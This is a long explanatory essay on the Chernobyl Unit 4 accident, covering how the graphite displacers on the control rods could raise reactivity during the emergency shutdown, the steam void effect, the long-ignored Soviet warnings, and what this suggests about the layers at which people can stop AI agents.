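# The Chernobyl shutdown transient as a precedent for AI stop mechanisms

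## Shutting down a reactor and stopping an AI system

A nuclear reactor has an emergency shutdown system so that its operators can end the chain reaction quickly when something goes wrong. On 26 April 1986, the operators of Unit 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine used that system, and a surge of power destroyed the reactor seconds later. Investigators later established that the shutdown rods, on the first part of their way into the core, could speed the chain reaction up before they slowed it down. The main international account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and usually cited as INSAG-7. It was written by a group of experts who advise the head of the IAEA. Nobody knows for certain what began the surge, but the group judged that inserting the rods had probably contributed decisively to it.

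Proposals for controlling AI systems often assume that people can switch a system off as a last resort. If switching it off can itself do harm, even briefly, the designers of the switch need to know when that happens and how bad it gets. The nuclear physics of the Chernobyl shutdown does not apply to software, but the pattern might, in which a protective action does immediate harm and its benefit arrives later. Judging whether it applies requires some physics, to understand what happened inside the reactor.

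### How a reactor runs and how it stops

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium nuclei. A neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus splits and releases two or three new neutrons, and some of these split other nuclei. The *Full-Text Glossary* of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines this chain reaction as self-sustaining when it releases at least as many neutrons as are lost by escaping the core or being absorbed by material that cannot split.

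Engineers follow the balance from one generation of neutrons to the next. They divide the number of neutrons in one generation by the number in the generation before and call the result the multiplication factor, k. At k = 1 the reactor is "critical", which sounds alarming but describes any reactor running at steady power. Reactivity, usually written ρ, measures how far a reactor is from that steady condition. The DOE's *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*, a training text from the US Department of Energy, gives the formula:

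ρ = (k − 1) / k

The chain reaction grows when reactivity is positive and dies away when it is negative. With k at 1.002, reactivity is only about 0.002, and in the DOE's worked example 1,000 neutrons become 1,105 after fifty generations. But a generation lasts about a thousandth of a second. If every neutron were released on that timescale, the reactor's power would rise by about 10% every 0.05 seconds, too fast for any mechanical system to keep up.

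Control is possible because a small minority of neutrons come late. Most leave at the instant of fission (engineers call these prompt neutrons), but in uranium-235 about 0.65% emerge afterwards, from fission fragments that decay over anything from milliseconds to minutes. This delayed fraction is beta (β). The average delay is about 13 seconds, so long that even 0.65% of the neutrons changes the picture. The average neutron lifetime goes from 0.001 seconds to

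0.9935 × 0.001 + 0.0065 × 13 ≈ 0.085 seconds.

At a reactivity of +0.0005, power would rise by about 65% in one second if all neutrons were prompt. Delayed neutrons reduce the rise to about 0.6%, which leaves time to react.

Delayed neutrons hold back the chain reaction only while reactivity is below β. Once it reaches β, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction on their own, and above +1β power rises too fast to control. Reactor engineers therefore like to state reactivity in multiples of β. A change of +4β, with nothing to offset it, takes a steady reactor far beyond the point where anyone could intervene.

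Operators adjust reactivity with control rods, long rods of a material that absorbs neutrons (boron carbide in the Chernobyl design). Lowering a rod into the core reduces the number of neutrons available to split uranium, and raising it increases that number. An emergency shutdown is called a scram, which the NRC's entry *Scram* defines as the sudden shutting down of a reactor, usually by rapid insertion of the control rods, either automatically or by an operator. The manual scram button at Chernobyl was AZ-5 (EPS-5 in the English text of INSAG-7).

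Neutrons released by fission move too fast to split uranium-235 efficiently, so most reactors contain a moderator to slow them down. A moderator is a material made of light atoms, such as water or graphite, and neutrons lose speed as they repeatedly collide with those atoms.

The other is xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons very strongly. About 95% of it comes from the decay of another fission product, iodine-135, which has a half-life of six to seven hours. A reactor at high power destroys much of its xenon as fast as it forms, because xenon-135 that captures a neutron becomes an isotope that absorbs few neutrons. When the operators reduce power, this destruction slows at once, but the iodine formed at the higher power keeps decaying into xenon. According to the DOE, xenon builds up for seven or eight hours after a cut from full power to half, then begins to fall. To hold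 the reactor at its new level through those hours, the operators have to pull control rods out.

### The Chernobyl reactor

Unit 4 was an RBMK-1000, a Soviet design whose Russian initials stand for "high-power channel reactor". Its core was a graphite stack 7 m high and 11.8 m across, with 1,660 vertical tubes running through it, each 8 cm wide and holding a bundle of fuel. Water entered the tubes from below at about 270°C and partly boiled on the way up, and the steam drove two turbines. At full output the reactor produced 3,200 megawatts (MW) of heat, enough for about 1,000 MW of electricity. No other type of power reactor combines a graphite moderator with water cooling, according to *RBMK Reactors* by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's international trade body.

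The reactor had 211 control rods, each in its own water-filled channel. Twenty-four short rods entered from below to even out the power between the top and bottom of the core, and the rest entered from above. A fully raised rod took 18 seconds to insert fully, mainly because it fitted its channel so closely that the water slowed its fall.

The core's size alone made the reactor harder to control. Events in one part had only a weak influence on distant parts, and the IAEA's advisers compared controlling the power to running several independent reactors in the same space. A reading for the whole core could look acceptable while one region was approaching a dangerous state.

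Engineers call steam bubbles in the coolant "voids", and the void coefficient is the change in reactivity for a given change in the proportion of steam. In most water-cooled reactors the water is also the moderator. If power rises and more water boils away, fewer neutrons slow down, the chain reaction weakens, and the rise tends to correct itself. In an RBMK, graphite slows the neutrons, and it stays in place when the water boils. The water mostly absorbs neutrons, and steam absorbs far fewer because it is much less dense. More power therefore made more steam, which left more neutrons free to raise the power further.

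The strength of this effect depended on what else in the core was absorbing neutrons. A newly loaded RBMK contained about 240 additional boron absorbers, and losing all its water would have lowered reactivity by 2β. As the fuel burned down, operators removed the additional absorbers to keep the reaction going. The water then accounted for a larger share of the remaining absorption, so losing it did more to raise reactivity. Calculations made after the accident put the effect of losing all the water at between +4β and +5β for a reactor that had settled into its regular refuelling cycle. Unit 4 had one additional absorber left in April 1986.

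Steam was one of several influences on reactivity. Hotter fuel, for example, captures more neutrons without splitting, which works against a rise in power. In normal running, such effects were strong enough that an increase in power still reduced reactivity overall. In the hours before the accident, however, the contribution of the steam had grown until it "overwhelmed the other components", in the World Nuclear Association's words, and any increase in power caused a further increase.

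The position of the control rods played a large part in this, and the operators summarised it with one number, the operating reactivity margin (ORM). The ORM is the amount of rod absorption still in the core, counted in equivalent fully inserted rods, so several partly lowered rods may together count as one. Equivalently, it is the reactivity the core would gain if every rod came out, divided by the worth of a standard rod. The plant's operating procedures called for an ORM of 26 to 30 rods at full, steady power. Running with fewer than 26 required the Chief Engineer's permission, and at 15 the operators had to shut the reactor down immediately. A computer about 50 m from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the ORM, and the operators had no dial that showed it.

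A low ORM is dangerous, even though it means that nearly all the rods are available to insert. A rod outside the core absorbs nothing, so every rod the operators withdrew made the steam effect stronger. A rod at the very top of its channel must also travel some distance before it can remove much reactivity. The IAEA's advisers pointed out that safety rods protect against a sudden surge only if they begin to cut reactivity substantially as soon as they enter. The ORM cannot guarantee this because it is a single total, and fifteen rods' worth of absorption can come from very different arrangements of rods, some much slower to act than others.

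In the early hours of 26 April 1986, the staff were testing whether a turbine spinning down without steam could briefly power some of the cooling pumps. They had planned to run the test at 700 MW of heat, but the power fell and they could not restore it to that level, so they went ahead at 200 MW. Xenon had built up, and they had withdrawn almost all the control rods to compensate. Later calculations put the operating reactivity margin (ORM) at the equivalent of six to eight rods. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed AZ-5, the emergency shutdown button. The rods started down, led by graphite sections that could add reactivity at the bottom of the core before the absorbers arrived, and within seconds the reactor could no longer be saved.

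### What there is to stop in an AI system

Stopping a chatbot that only answers questions is simple. The user closes the window, usually leaving behind only an unfinished reply. It is less simple to stop an AI agent, which is a system that carries out tasks in many steps by using software tools, accounts and other programs. An agent is normally built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Some of the text it produces consists of commands, such as to look up a customer, change a file or send a message. Other software executes the commands and returns the results to the model, which then produces the next command. This loop may run for a few minutes or for days.

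By the time anyone intervenes, the agent may already have changed many things outside itself. If it is moving a company's records to a new database and has deleted some of the old entries but not yet written the new ones, stopping the model does not restore the deleted entries.

"Switching off the AI" can also mean quite different things, depending on where people intervene. Any deliberate interruption counts as a stop action, and there are at least five levels at which one can take place:

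- A user, or a program that monitors the agent, can cancel one action or end one session, which halts that piece of work and leaves everything else running.

- An administrator can revoke the agent's credentials and tools (its passwords, access keys and permissions), after which the model can still produce commands but the systems that depend on those permissions will refuse them.

- The company that runs the model can close its public access point, the interface through which customers' software sends requests, and so interrupt every product and agent that relies on that interface.

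- The operator of a data centre can shut down the computers or cut their power, which stops whatever is running on them, including any program that was in the middle of cleaning up after an earlier fault.

- A government can order a company to withdraw a whole service, where the law gives it that power, and the company then has to choose the technical means and the timing.

The operators at Chernobyl sat in the control room with one button for one reactor, yet they had no up-to-date figure for the margin that would have warned them about the state of the rods. A person who stops an AI system can be much further removed from the work they interrupt. When cancelling a single session, they can often look at the half-finished task first and decide whether to let the current step complete. But cutting the power to a data centre may interrupt thousands of tasks for hundreds of customers, and the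 person who does it will seldom know which tasks are at a safe stopping point.

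## How inserting the control rods raised reactivity at Chernobyl

Most control rods in an RBMK had an absorber with a graphite section about 4.5 m long, called the displacer, hanging below it. When the operators pulled an absorber up out of the core, the displacer moved into the space below it and kept water out of that part of the channel. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water does, so raising a rod with a displacer added more reactivity than raising one with only water beneath it. This gave the operators a wider range of control from each rod. Accounts of the accident often call the displacer a graphite "tip", which is misleading because it spanned almost two-thirds of the core's height.

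### The first 1.25 metres of travel

The trouble came from the water at the two ends of the displacer. When a rod stood at its upper stop, the absorber was above the 7 m core and the displacer sat in the middle of it, according to the dimensions the IAEA's advisers published. That left 1.25 m of water at the top of the channel, around the telescopic link that joined the two parts, and another 1.25 m at the bottom. By the time the rod had moved down 1.25 m, the contents of the channel had changed:

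| Part of the channel | Rod fully withdrawn | Rod 1.25 m lower | Effect on reactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1.25 m | Water | Absorber | Large fall |
| Next 1.25 m | Graphite | Water | Small fall |
| Middle 3.25 m | Graphite | Graphite | None |
| Bottom 1.25 m | Water | Graphite | Rise |

The defect was that graphite on the descending rods pushed water out of the bottom of the core. This can raise reactivity, and engineers call that rise the positive scram effect. The rods moved at 0.4 m per second, so this stage took about three seconds of an 18-second insertion. After that, the graphite had no water left to push out at the bottom, and further travel only carried the absorber deeper.

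Whether the rod as a whole raised or lowered reactivity depended on how much each part of the channel mattered to the chain reaction. A sum with invented numbers makes this clearer. Count the replacement of water by graphite in one layer as +1, the replacement of graphite by water as −1, and the replacement of water by absorber as −3. Number the layers 1 to 5 from the top, with layers 3 and 4 making up the unchanged middle. Then give each layer a weight, w, for its neutron importance, meaning how strongly a change at that height affects the chain reaction:

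net change = −3·w1 − w2 + w5

If every layer has a weight of 1, the result is −3, so inserting the rod lowers reactivity. If there are few neutrons near the top and many near the bottom, the weights might be 0.3, 0.5 and 2. The result is then −0.9 − 0.5 + 2 = +0.6, so the same rod movement raises reactivity.

If the weights stayed fixed, the rise would not last. After another 1.25 m of travel, the absorber would also fill the second layer, where it replaces graphite (−4 on this scale), and the water around the link would have moved into the layer below. If that layer also has a weight of 0.5, the total is −0.9 − 2 − 0.5 + 2 = −1.4, so the rod would be reducing reactivity again about six seconds after the start.

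The numbers are made up, but large differences in weight were realistic for this reactor. Its designers had calculated that when the reactor ran at low power, local power could exceed ten times the average, and that a rod in such a peak could be tens of times as effective as one far from it.

### Why the shape of the neutron distribution decided the sign

Chan and Dastur (1989), in *The Sensitivity of Positive Scram Reactivity to Neutronic Decoupling in the RBMK-1000*, calculated how a scram would change reactivity for many vertical distributions of neutrons in the core. The scram reduced reactivity when the distribution was convex, with its peak near mid-height, but increased it when the distribution was concave, with a dip in the middle. The size of the increase hardly changed over a wide range of distortions. They concluded that some positive scram reactivity had very probably started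 the power surge, unless a significant number of absorbers had been in the core beforehand to keep the distribution convex, but nearly all of them had been withdrawn.

Mercier, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A simplified analysis of the Chernobyl accident*, repeated the test with a modern code that simulates the random paths of individual neutrons through the materials. They modelled a block of nine channels, seven with fuel and two with control rods, and compared fully raised rods with rods that had just begun to enter. Starting to insert the rods lowered the multiplication factor from 1.2509 to 1.2466 in a clean core, but raised it from 1.2370 to 1.2419 when there was xenon in the upper half of the core. The statistical uncertainty in each figure, about 0.0002, is too small to explain the change of sign.

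The size of the change is less reliable, because the calculation treated the core as infinitely wide and put control rods in two of every nine channels, against about one in nine in the real reactor. It also placed the xenon differently from Soviet reconstructions of the night of the accident, which put most of it in the middle of the core, with a power peak below it and a larger one above. The calculation by Mercier and colleagues therefore confirms that a rod of this design can either raise or lower reactivity, but it does not reconstruct the state of Unit 4.

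The larger upper peak did not ensure that inserting the rods would lower reactivity, because by then the upper and lower halves of the core were behaving almost as separate reactors. The absorbers were about to enter the upper half, where more of the power was, and a heavy weight at the top would make the result negative on the invented scale above. But that sum treats the core as a single connected reactor.

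Xenon in the middle of the core absorbed many of the neutrons that would otherwise have passed between the upper and lower halves. The IAEA's advisers describe the chain reactions in the two halves as almost independent just before the accident. In that condition, a loss of reactivity in the upper half does little to restrain the lower half. If the rods make the lower half supercritical, meaning its chain reaction can grow without help from the rest of the core, that reaction will grow while the one in the upper half dies away.

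In another invented example, suppose the upper half of the core is producing 150 MW and the lower half 50 MW, and that once the rods move, the upper half's power halves every second while the lower half's doubles. Total power falls from 200 MW to 175 MW after one second, then rises to about 238 MW after two and 419 MW after three, when nearly all of it comes from the lower half. Unit 4's power recorder, which took its signal from detectors around the outside of the core, also showed a small decrease followed by an increase. Soviet calculations likewise showed practically all the power moving into a zone about 2 m high in the lower part of the core.

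### How the withdrawn rods removed the protection

The operating reactivity margin (ORM) matters here because it reflects how many rods stood at the very top of their channels. A commission of the Soviet nuclear regulator, chaired by N. A. Shteynberg, compared three cases in a 1991 report that the IAEA reprinted as an annex. The figures come from calculations made after the accident:

| ORM (equivalent rods) | Effect of pressing AZ-5 |
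|---|---|
| About 30 | Strongly negative reactivity |
| About 15 | Less than 1β of negative reactivity in the first six seconds |
| 7 | Positive reactivity for the first eight seconds |

The commission's example of an ORM of 30 is a core with about a hundred rods each lowered 1.4 m. A rod at that depth has already travelled further than 1.25 m, so its displacer has pushed out the water at the bottom and its absorber is inside the core. If it moves any further, it can only reduce reactivity. A fully withdrawn rod still has the harmful part of its journey ahead of it. (The rods that replaced this design after the accident leave no column of water at the bottom.)

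Even at the 15-rod limit, the rods would have needed more than six seconds to remove 1β of reactivity, while the loss of all cooling water could add 4β or 5β. At an ORM of 7, the rods raised reactivity for almost half of their 18-second journey, much longer than the three seconds the displacers took to push out the bottom water. The shift of neutrons described above is probably the reason. As the chain reaction became concentrated in the lower half of the core, the graphite there had more effect on reactivity, and the absorbers descending through the upper half had less.

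The IAEA's advisers judged that having so many rods fully withdrawn would have compromised emergency protection even without the positive scram effect from the displacers, because absorbers that started from the very top were slow to take effect.

### How steam enlarged the rise

The rods could add only a limited amount of reactivity, because each channel had only 1.25 m of water at the bottom for the rod to displace. In an account published by Nuclear Engineering International, Anatoly Dyatlov later cited calculations that put the addition at about 1β. Dyatlov was the deputy chief engineer who drew up the turbine test, and he was in the control room that night. He went to prison over the accident and blamed the reactor's design alone, so he had a stake in this account. After the rods' addition, steam could add much more reactivity through the void effect.

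Conditions in the cooling circuit meant that steam and power could easily drive each other upwards once the lower core began to heat up. All eight main pumps were running, two more than usual, while the reactor produced only 200 MW. Water was entering the core about 3°C below its boiling point, and the little steam present had formed near the top. Extra heat in the lower part could therefore start boiling along stretches of channel that had held only liquid. At such low power, a given increase in heat also produced far more steam by volume than it would have at full power.

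The Shteynberg commission then traced how this could destroy the reactor. Japanese experiments on similar fuel had found that it begins to disintegrate at about 220 calories of heat per gram, ruptures at 285, and explodes into small pieces at 320. Hot fuel fragments would have boiled the surrounding water and burst the tubes containing the fuel. The commission thought substantial damage to three or four fuel assemblies would have been enough to lift the structure above the core and jam all the control rods, which were then only about halfway down. Burst tubes also released the pressure in the cooling circuit, so water throughout the core flashed into steam and produced the full void effect.

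Mercier and colleagues propose a somewhat different order of events. In their simplified model, the rods raise power enough to add a billion joules of heat to the water very quickly, the amount an extra 1,000 MW would deliver in one second. If the water is all liquid, its pressure jumps from 8 to 200 megapascals and a shock wave breaks about half the pressure tubes outside the core. The water in those tubes boils away within about a second, and the large void effect then drives the final surge. The first step depends heavily on assuming that the water is all liquid. With 14% steam mixed in, the pressure would reach only 35 megapascals, because steam is much easier to compress.

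### The last 45 seconds on record

The plant's instruments were not built to record an event this fast. The main logging program could store some readings every second, but these did not include the reactor's power or reactivity, and it tracked only nine of the 211 control rods. It had also stopped three times in the preceding hour when the computer restarted. The last full snapshot of the core dates from 01:22:30, and nobody used it to calculate the ORM until after the accident. The first calculation used a standard power distribution curve and gave 1.9 rods. When analysts used the measured distribution, they got the figure of six to eight.

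The entries below come from the chronologies in the two Soviet annexes to the IAEA report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:23:04 | Staff shut off steam to the turbine. Four of the eight main pumps, drawing on the slowing turbine's electricity, began to lose speed. |
| 01:23:40 | An operator pressed AZ-5, and the rods started down. |
| 01:23:43 | Alarms registered excessive power and an excessive rate of increase. Power had passed 530 MW. |
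| 01:23:46 | The four slowing pumps lost their electricity supply. |
| 01:23:47 | Flow through the other four pumps fell by 40%. Pressure rose sharply in the drums that separate steam from water. |
| 01:23:48 | Flow through those four pumps returned almost to its earlier level, while pressure in the drums kept rising. |
| 01:23:49 | An alarm registered high pressure in the space around the core, a sign of a burst fuel channel. The rod drives lost power. |

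The control engineer's log then records severe shocks at 01:24 and rods that had stopped before reaching the bottom. Dyatlov remembered a large explosion at 01:23:46 or 01:23:47, followed a second or two later by another that seemed larger.

Between 01:23:04 and 01:23:40, the record shows nothing that required an emergency shutdown. Water flow fell by 10 to 15%, but the extra steam added very little reactivity, according to both Soviet and American calculations. The commission found no increase in power during those 36 seconds, so its reading of the data does not support Mercier and colleagues' claim that the staff were reacting to one. It could not establish why the operator pressed the button. Dyatlov's explanation, in Nuclear Engineering International, is that the staff had agreed beforehand to shut the reactor down as part of the test. He describes a quiet control room in which the shift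 foreman told the operator to press the button and neither seemed particularly concerned.

### What the calculations reproduce

The case for the positive scram effect rests largely on computer models, because the instruments did not record most of the event. By 1991 Soviet institutes had built three models that simulated both the neutrons and the cooling water in three dimensions. The Kurchatov Institute, which had overall scientific responsibility for the RBMK, built one. The reactor's designer, the Scientific Research and Design Institute for Power Technology, built another. An institute for nuclear plant operation built the third with nuclear researchers in Kiev.

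All three groups started from the state of the core at 01:22:30 and simulated the insertion of all the rods. In each simulation, reactivity fell during the first second. The neutrons then shifted towards the bottom of the core, and reactivity and power began to rise. The groups traced the rise to the displacers pushing water out of the lower core.

The three institutes disagreed about the size of the power surge. Power peaked at 3.5 times its starting value in the design institute's model, about 9 times in the operating institute's and about 80 times in the Kurchatov Institute's. From a starting power of 200 MW, the lowest estimate gives a peak of 700 MW, which the reactor exceeded in normal operation, and the highest gives 16,000 MW, five times its full output. Even the smallest surge could have caused damage, because all three models showed the power concentrated in a small part of the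 core. The institutes disagreed about whether the fuel there would have broken up.

The timing is a second problem. The alarms at 01:23:43 show that power had risen from about 200 MW to more than 530 MW within three seconds of the button being pressed. None of the three models reproduces a rise that fast, as the Soviet expert group acknowledged in its annex to the IAEA report. The Shteynberg commission was less strict and had judged that a calculation by the operating institute and its partners did not contradict the signals logged three, six and nine seconds after the press.

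D'Angelo (1997) later ran the case on an independent French code, trying several assumptions about how power was distributed between the top and bottom of the core. With a distribution close to the one recorded about two minutes before the accident, the results closely matched the Soviet simulation of the first seconds, and they also failed to explain the alarms. An error peculiar to one Soviet code is therefore unlikely to explain the mismatch.

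Uncertainty about the starting state could account for much of the variation in the calculated surge. In the commission's preferred calculation, varying the initial power distribution by no more than 20% resulted in total power of either 31 or 64 times its initial value after 6.5 seconds, with fuel reaching its breaking point in either 5 or 40 assemblies. The snapshot that supplied the starting conditions was 70 seconds old when the operator pressed AZ-5, and the turbine valves had closed in the meantime. The models therefore give good support for the direction of the effect and the downward shift of power, but much weaker support for any particular size of surge.

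### The dispute over the initiating cause

The Shteynberg commission held that pressing AZ-5 initiated the accident. On its account, the displacers caused the first increase in reactivity, the absorbers were too slow and too far out of the core to suppress it, and steam then raised reactivity further. The commission based this conclusion partly on the elimination of other explanations. In 1986 the Kurchatov Institute had compared thirteen proposed scenarios with the recorded data, including sabotage, a hydrogen explosion, a broken pipe and pump failure. It found that all except the displacer effect contradicted the data. Later inspections of the rooms that housed the cooling circuit found no damage that could have preceded the accident.

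The design institute accepted that the rods had pushed power towards the bottom of the core, but its calculations put the local surges below the level that would damage fuel. It concluded that something else must have contributed, and suggested several possibilities:

- steam bubbles forming in the pumps and disrupting the flow,
- water boiling at the entrance to the core,
- small leaks in the lower pipework,
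- safety valves opening briefly,
- the slowing pumps disconnecting before the scram signal.

The institute had designed the rods, so it had a stake in the answer. Its argument could still be right, because the alarms remain unexplained. If power rose faster than the rods can account for in any of the models, another source of reactivity is one possible explanation.

The commission replied that nobody had produced quantitative evidence for any of these additions in four years of investigation. The pumps' designers had found that the margin against steam bubbles was smallest around 01:23:00 and still adequate then. The evidence on when the pumps disconnected is less consistent. According to the commission, a separate recorder of electrical signals shows that they disconnected about six seconds after the operator pressed AZ-5, too late to have started anything. According to the expert group's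 annex, however, the same pumps ran for 36.2 seconds from the start of the test, which would mean they disconnected at almost the same moment the button was pressed. The group also states that nobody knows exactly when staff switched that recorder on.

Late in 1986, before Soviet experts had acknowledged the positive scram effect, some analysts outside the Soviet Union tried to reproduce the published course of the surge from steam alone. They found this difficult with the void coefficients that seemed right for the state of the core, so they looked for an additional mechanism. Their detailed analysis indicated that the rods and steam together could generate a surge of about the right severity.

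The IAEA's advisers wrote that the insertion of the rods was "probably a decisive contributory factor", and that steam had probably also added some reactivity as the flow of water declined. This view did not fully match either Soviet position. The advisers doubted that the exact cause mattered much for safety, because a pump failure or a burst fuel channel could have set off almost the same accident in a reactor in that condition. In their view, it was enough that the rods could have been the cause.

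*Time-independent neutronic analysis of the Chernobyl accident*, by researchers at the Italian energy agency ENEA, is the clearest dissent. It estimates the reactivity from steam and from the rods separately, for a range of rod positions and fuel conditions. The steam contributed most, and the rods had "only a minor role in the reactivity balance". This conflicts less with the commission's account than it seems to. If the rods supplied about 1β and the steam several times as much, the rods' share was small but could still have triggered the increase in steam. The finding does count against any account in which the rods alone destroyed the reactor.

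Recent work at the Kurchatov Institute fits this division of roles. Krayushkin and Davydova (2018), in *Thirty Years after the Chernobyl Accident*, recalculated the positive scram effect with a new version of the institute's reactor code and regard the effect as the trigger. Bazulin and Fedosov (2026), in *The Role of Reactivity Effects in the Chernobyl Accident*, examined five sources of positive reactivity: the rods, steam in the fuel channels, the loss of water from the rods' own cooling circuit, the heating of the graphite and the burning away of xenon. They concluded that only the five combined could explain the scale of the destruction, including the evaporation of fuel and the scattering of graphite.

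The evidence therefore best supports the rods as the trigger, though this has not been proven, and steam as the source of most of the reactivity that followed. Whether the rods alone could have started the surge is unresolved.

### Whether a safe shutdown was still possible

The Shteynberg commission judged that by about 00:30, some 53 minutes before anyone pressed the emergency shutdown button, the operators could no longer have used it safely. The operating reactivity margin (ORM) was so low, it wrote, that the emergency system could not have operated without damaging the core, whether an alarm set it off or an operator used it after the test. The commission added that further studies would have to confirm this.

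Before the test, staff had disabled an automatic shutdown that would have started when the second turbine stopped. In 1986 the IAEA's advisers wrote that this shutdown would have saved the reactor, but by 1992 they thought it might well have destroyed the reactor at 01:23:04 instead of 36 seconds later. Dyatlov made the same claim in Nuclear Engineering International and said it also applied to cancelling the test and shutting down early.

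An RBMK could also reach this point without a reckless crew. In the commission's example, a reactor is running normally at full power, with a permitted ORM of 26, when an equipment fault makes the control system cut power to 200 or 300 MW. Xenon builds up, and after about an hour the ORM could be below 15. Any attempt to shut the reactor down at that stage, by hand or automatically, could have repeated the events of 26 April.

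All these judgements concern the emergency system, which inserted every available rod at once. They do not rule out a slower shutdown, in which the operators lowered a few rods at a time and gave the rest of the core time to compensate. The operators would have had to keep the lower half of the core under control throughout, using instruments that measured it poorly at low power. They also had no reason to try this. They knew the ORM as a guide to keeping power evenly spread through the core, and their instructions did not mention that a low ORM could cause an emergency shutdown to increase power, although tests at two plants had revealed this effect in 1983.

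## Why the defect was known and left in place

The first warnings came before the 1983 measurements. Over the ten years before the accident, engineers at several Soviet institutes found parts of the problem, wrote to each other about it and proposed repairs that most of the plants never received. Much of the record comes from the IAEA's reprint of the Shteynberg commission's report. The regulator behind the commission had an interest in finding fault with the designers, but the commission also criticised the regulator and cited the institutes' letters and reports by date.

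### How the designers arrived at these rods

The first draft of the RBMK, from 1965, had absorbers and displacers 7 m long, enough to cover the full height of the core. In later versions the designers shortened most of the absorbers to 6 m and then to 5 m, and cut the number of rods reserved for emergencies from 68 to about 20. They also considered a rod with no displacer, in a channel cooled by a thin film of water on its wall. Such a channel would have held very little water for a rod to push out, but the designers rejected this version because film cooling had not been tested enough.

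The designers also did not expect the reactor to make a full scram very often. RBMK plants supplied a large share of the power on their grids, so the design documents described the traditional approach of shutting down rapidly and completely on an emergency signal as unacceptable. Most emergency signals would instead reduce the reactor's power in a controlled way, and only a total loss of electrical power to the plant would drop every rod. The commission concluded that the designers had judged the emergency system by how well it served the electricity supply, when its proper function was nuclear safety.

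### The Leningrad accident and the 1977 proposal

On 30 November 1975, an accident at Unit 1 of the Leningrad plant, the first RBMK, destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the channel. The commission found this unconvincing, partly because the ministry responsible for the reactor's design then set up a group, in May 1976, to revise the basic safety requirements for the RBMK. Its resolution listed how the reactor's power behaved after an AZ-5 signal among the matters that still needed work. The Kurchatov Institute argued for an additional, faster emergency system to counter the reactivity that steam would add if a pipe burst. The group asked the design institute to check whether the existing system was adequate, but the plants still had no faster system when the Chernobyl accident happened ten years later.

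Before the Leningrad accident, the crew ran the reactor with an operating reactivity margin (ORM) well below 15 rods. Dyatlov wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the limits of 26 and 15 rods were added to the operating rules because of this accident. The people in charge of the other RBMK plants never learned the accident's real causes, so their operators received the limits without the full reason for them.

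On 22 February 1977, the design institute proposed that a scram should also drive the short rods up into the core from below. Their absorbers would have entered the region where the other rods' displacers were pushing out water. The commission describes the proposal as a way to offset the rise in reactivity those rods caused, which would mean the designers had recognised the positive scram effect more than six years before the tests at Ignalina. This is likely but not certain, because absorbers entering from below would have strengthened any scram and the commission does not quote the proposal's reasoning. Most RBMK units, including Chernobyl's Unit 4, never received the change.

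### The measurements and letters of 1983 and 1984

During the startup of two new reactors in November and December 1983, Unit 1 at Ignalina in Lithuania and Unit 4 at Chernobyl, engineers calibrated the control rods by moving them and measuring the change in reactivity. At both plants, rods inserted from the very top of their channels raised reactivity at first. The commissions supervising the startups proposed three remedies: a limit on withdrawing rods completely, a new rod that left no water at the bottom of the channel, and film cooling.

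The Kurchatov Institute went further in a letter of 23 December 1983. It described a reactor whose power had fallen to 50%, for example because one of its two turbines had been switched off. Xenon would build up, the ORM would fall, and the vertical distribution of power would become distorted. The institute warned that a scram in that condition might add reactivity, and that a more thorough analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. It asked for better rods and a careful study of abnormal conditions using the rods' measured behaviour. Until these were done, it wanted a limit on the number of rods that operators could withdraw completely. The commission thought these steps might have prevented the accident.

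Unit 4 passed through almost exactly this condition on the day before its destruction. It had been at about half power since before 04:00 on 25 April 1986. At 07:10 its computer reported an ORM of 13.2 rods, but the calculation left out 12 partly inserted automatic rods, so the true margin was higher. Dyatlov maintained that it was at least 15. The staff disconnected one turbine at 13:05. Nothing required a scram during those hours, and the ORM later recovered before falling again that night.

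The design institute gave its own account in a letter dated 2 February 1984 and signed by Y. M. Cherkashov, one of its deputy heads. An amateur English translation is on the website Forgotten Chernobyl, whose introduction wrongly credits the letter to Ignalina's operators. The translator warns that the technical language needs an expert reader, but the date and the main recommendation match those in the Shteynberg commission's report. The mailing list includes the Kurchatov Institute and the heads of the Kursk, Smolensk, Ignalina and Chernobyl plants.

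Cherkashov reported these results from Ignalina:

| Rods moved from the top | Largest initial rise in reactivity |
|---|---|
| Single manual control rod | 0.01β |
| Four automatic control rods | 0.03β |
| All 24 emergency rods | 0.03β |
| Every rod in the reactor, including those partly inserted | None |

He added that earlier calibrations at Chernobyl's Units 3 and 4 had shown slightly smaller rises. In the translation, Cherkashov calls the effect "a known phenomenon" and says that decisions on it had already been taken. As a result of one of these decisions, staff at all the operating reactors had already cut the displacers off the automatic rods. These rods had a shorter joint between absorber and displacer, which left about 2.5 m of water at the bottom of the channel, twice as much as under other rods. The designers could therefore act on the effect when they thought it was large enough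 to matter.

### Why a full scram showed no rise

Cherkashov explained the last row of the table correctly. In ordinary operation, up to a few dozen rods are already partway down. These rods reduce reactivity as soon as they start moving, and when all the rods move at once, this reduction hides the rise caused by the rods at the top.

Some invented figures illustrate how fragile this protection was. Of Unit 4's 211 rods, 187 entered from above. Suppose that 150 of them are fully withdrawn and each adds 0.003β of reactivity at first, while the other 37 are partly inserted and each removes 0.03β. The total is 0.45β − 1.11β, a fall of about 0.7β, and an engineer watching the instruments would see a normal shutdown. Now suppose the operators compensate for xenon by withdrawing all but five of the partly inserted rods. Each fully withdrawn rod still adds 0.003β at first, but only five rods are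 left to offset the increase, so the total becomes 0.55β − 0.15β, a rise of 0.4β.

A successful full scram therefore showed only that the emergency system worked when the rods started in that arrangement. Cherkashov's letter gives the explanation but does not apply it to a core without partly inserted rods.

The measured rises were small, which may also have reassured people. A rise of 0.03β is far below the 1β at which a reactor becomes uncontrollable, but it came from only 24 rods. Scaled up to 150 rods, it becomes about 0.2β, and the largest rise from a single manual rod becomes 1.5β. Neither figure is a proper prediction, because each rod's effect depends on the neutron distribution and on what the other rods are doing, but the range includes the figure of about 1β that Dyatlov later cited for the accident. Even this crude arithmetic would have given the designers a reason to calculate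 the worst case, but the commission found no sign that they had estimated the possible consequences.

### The limit of 150 withdrawn rods

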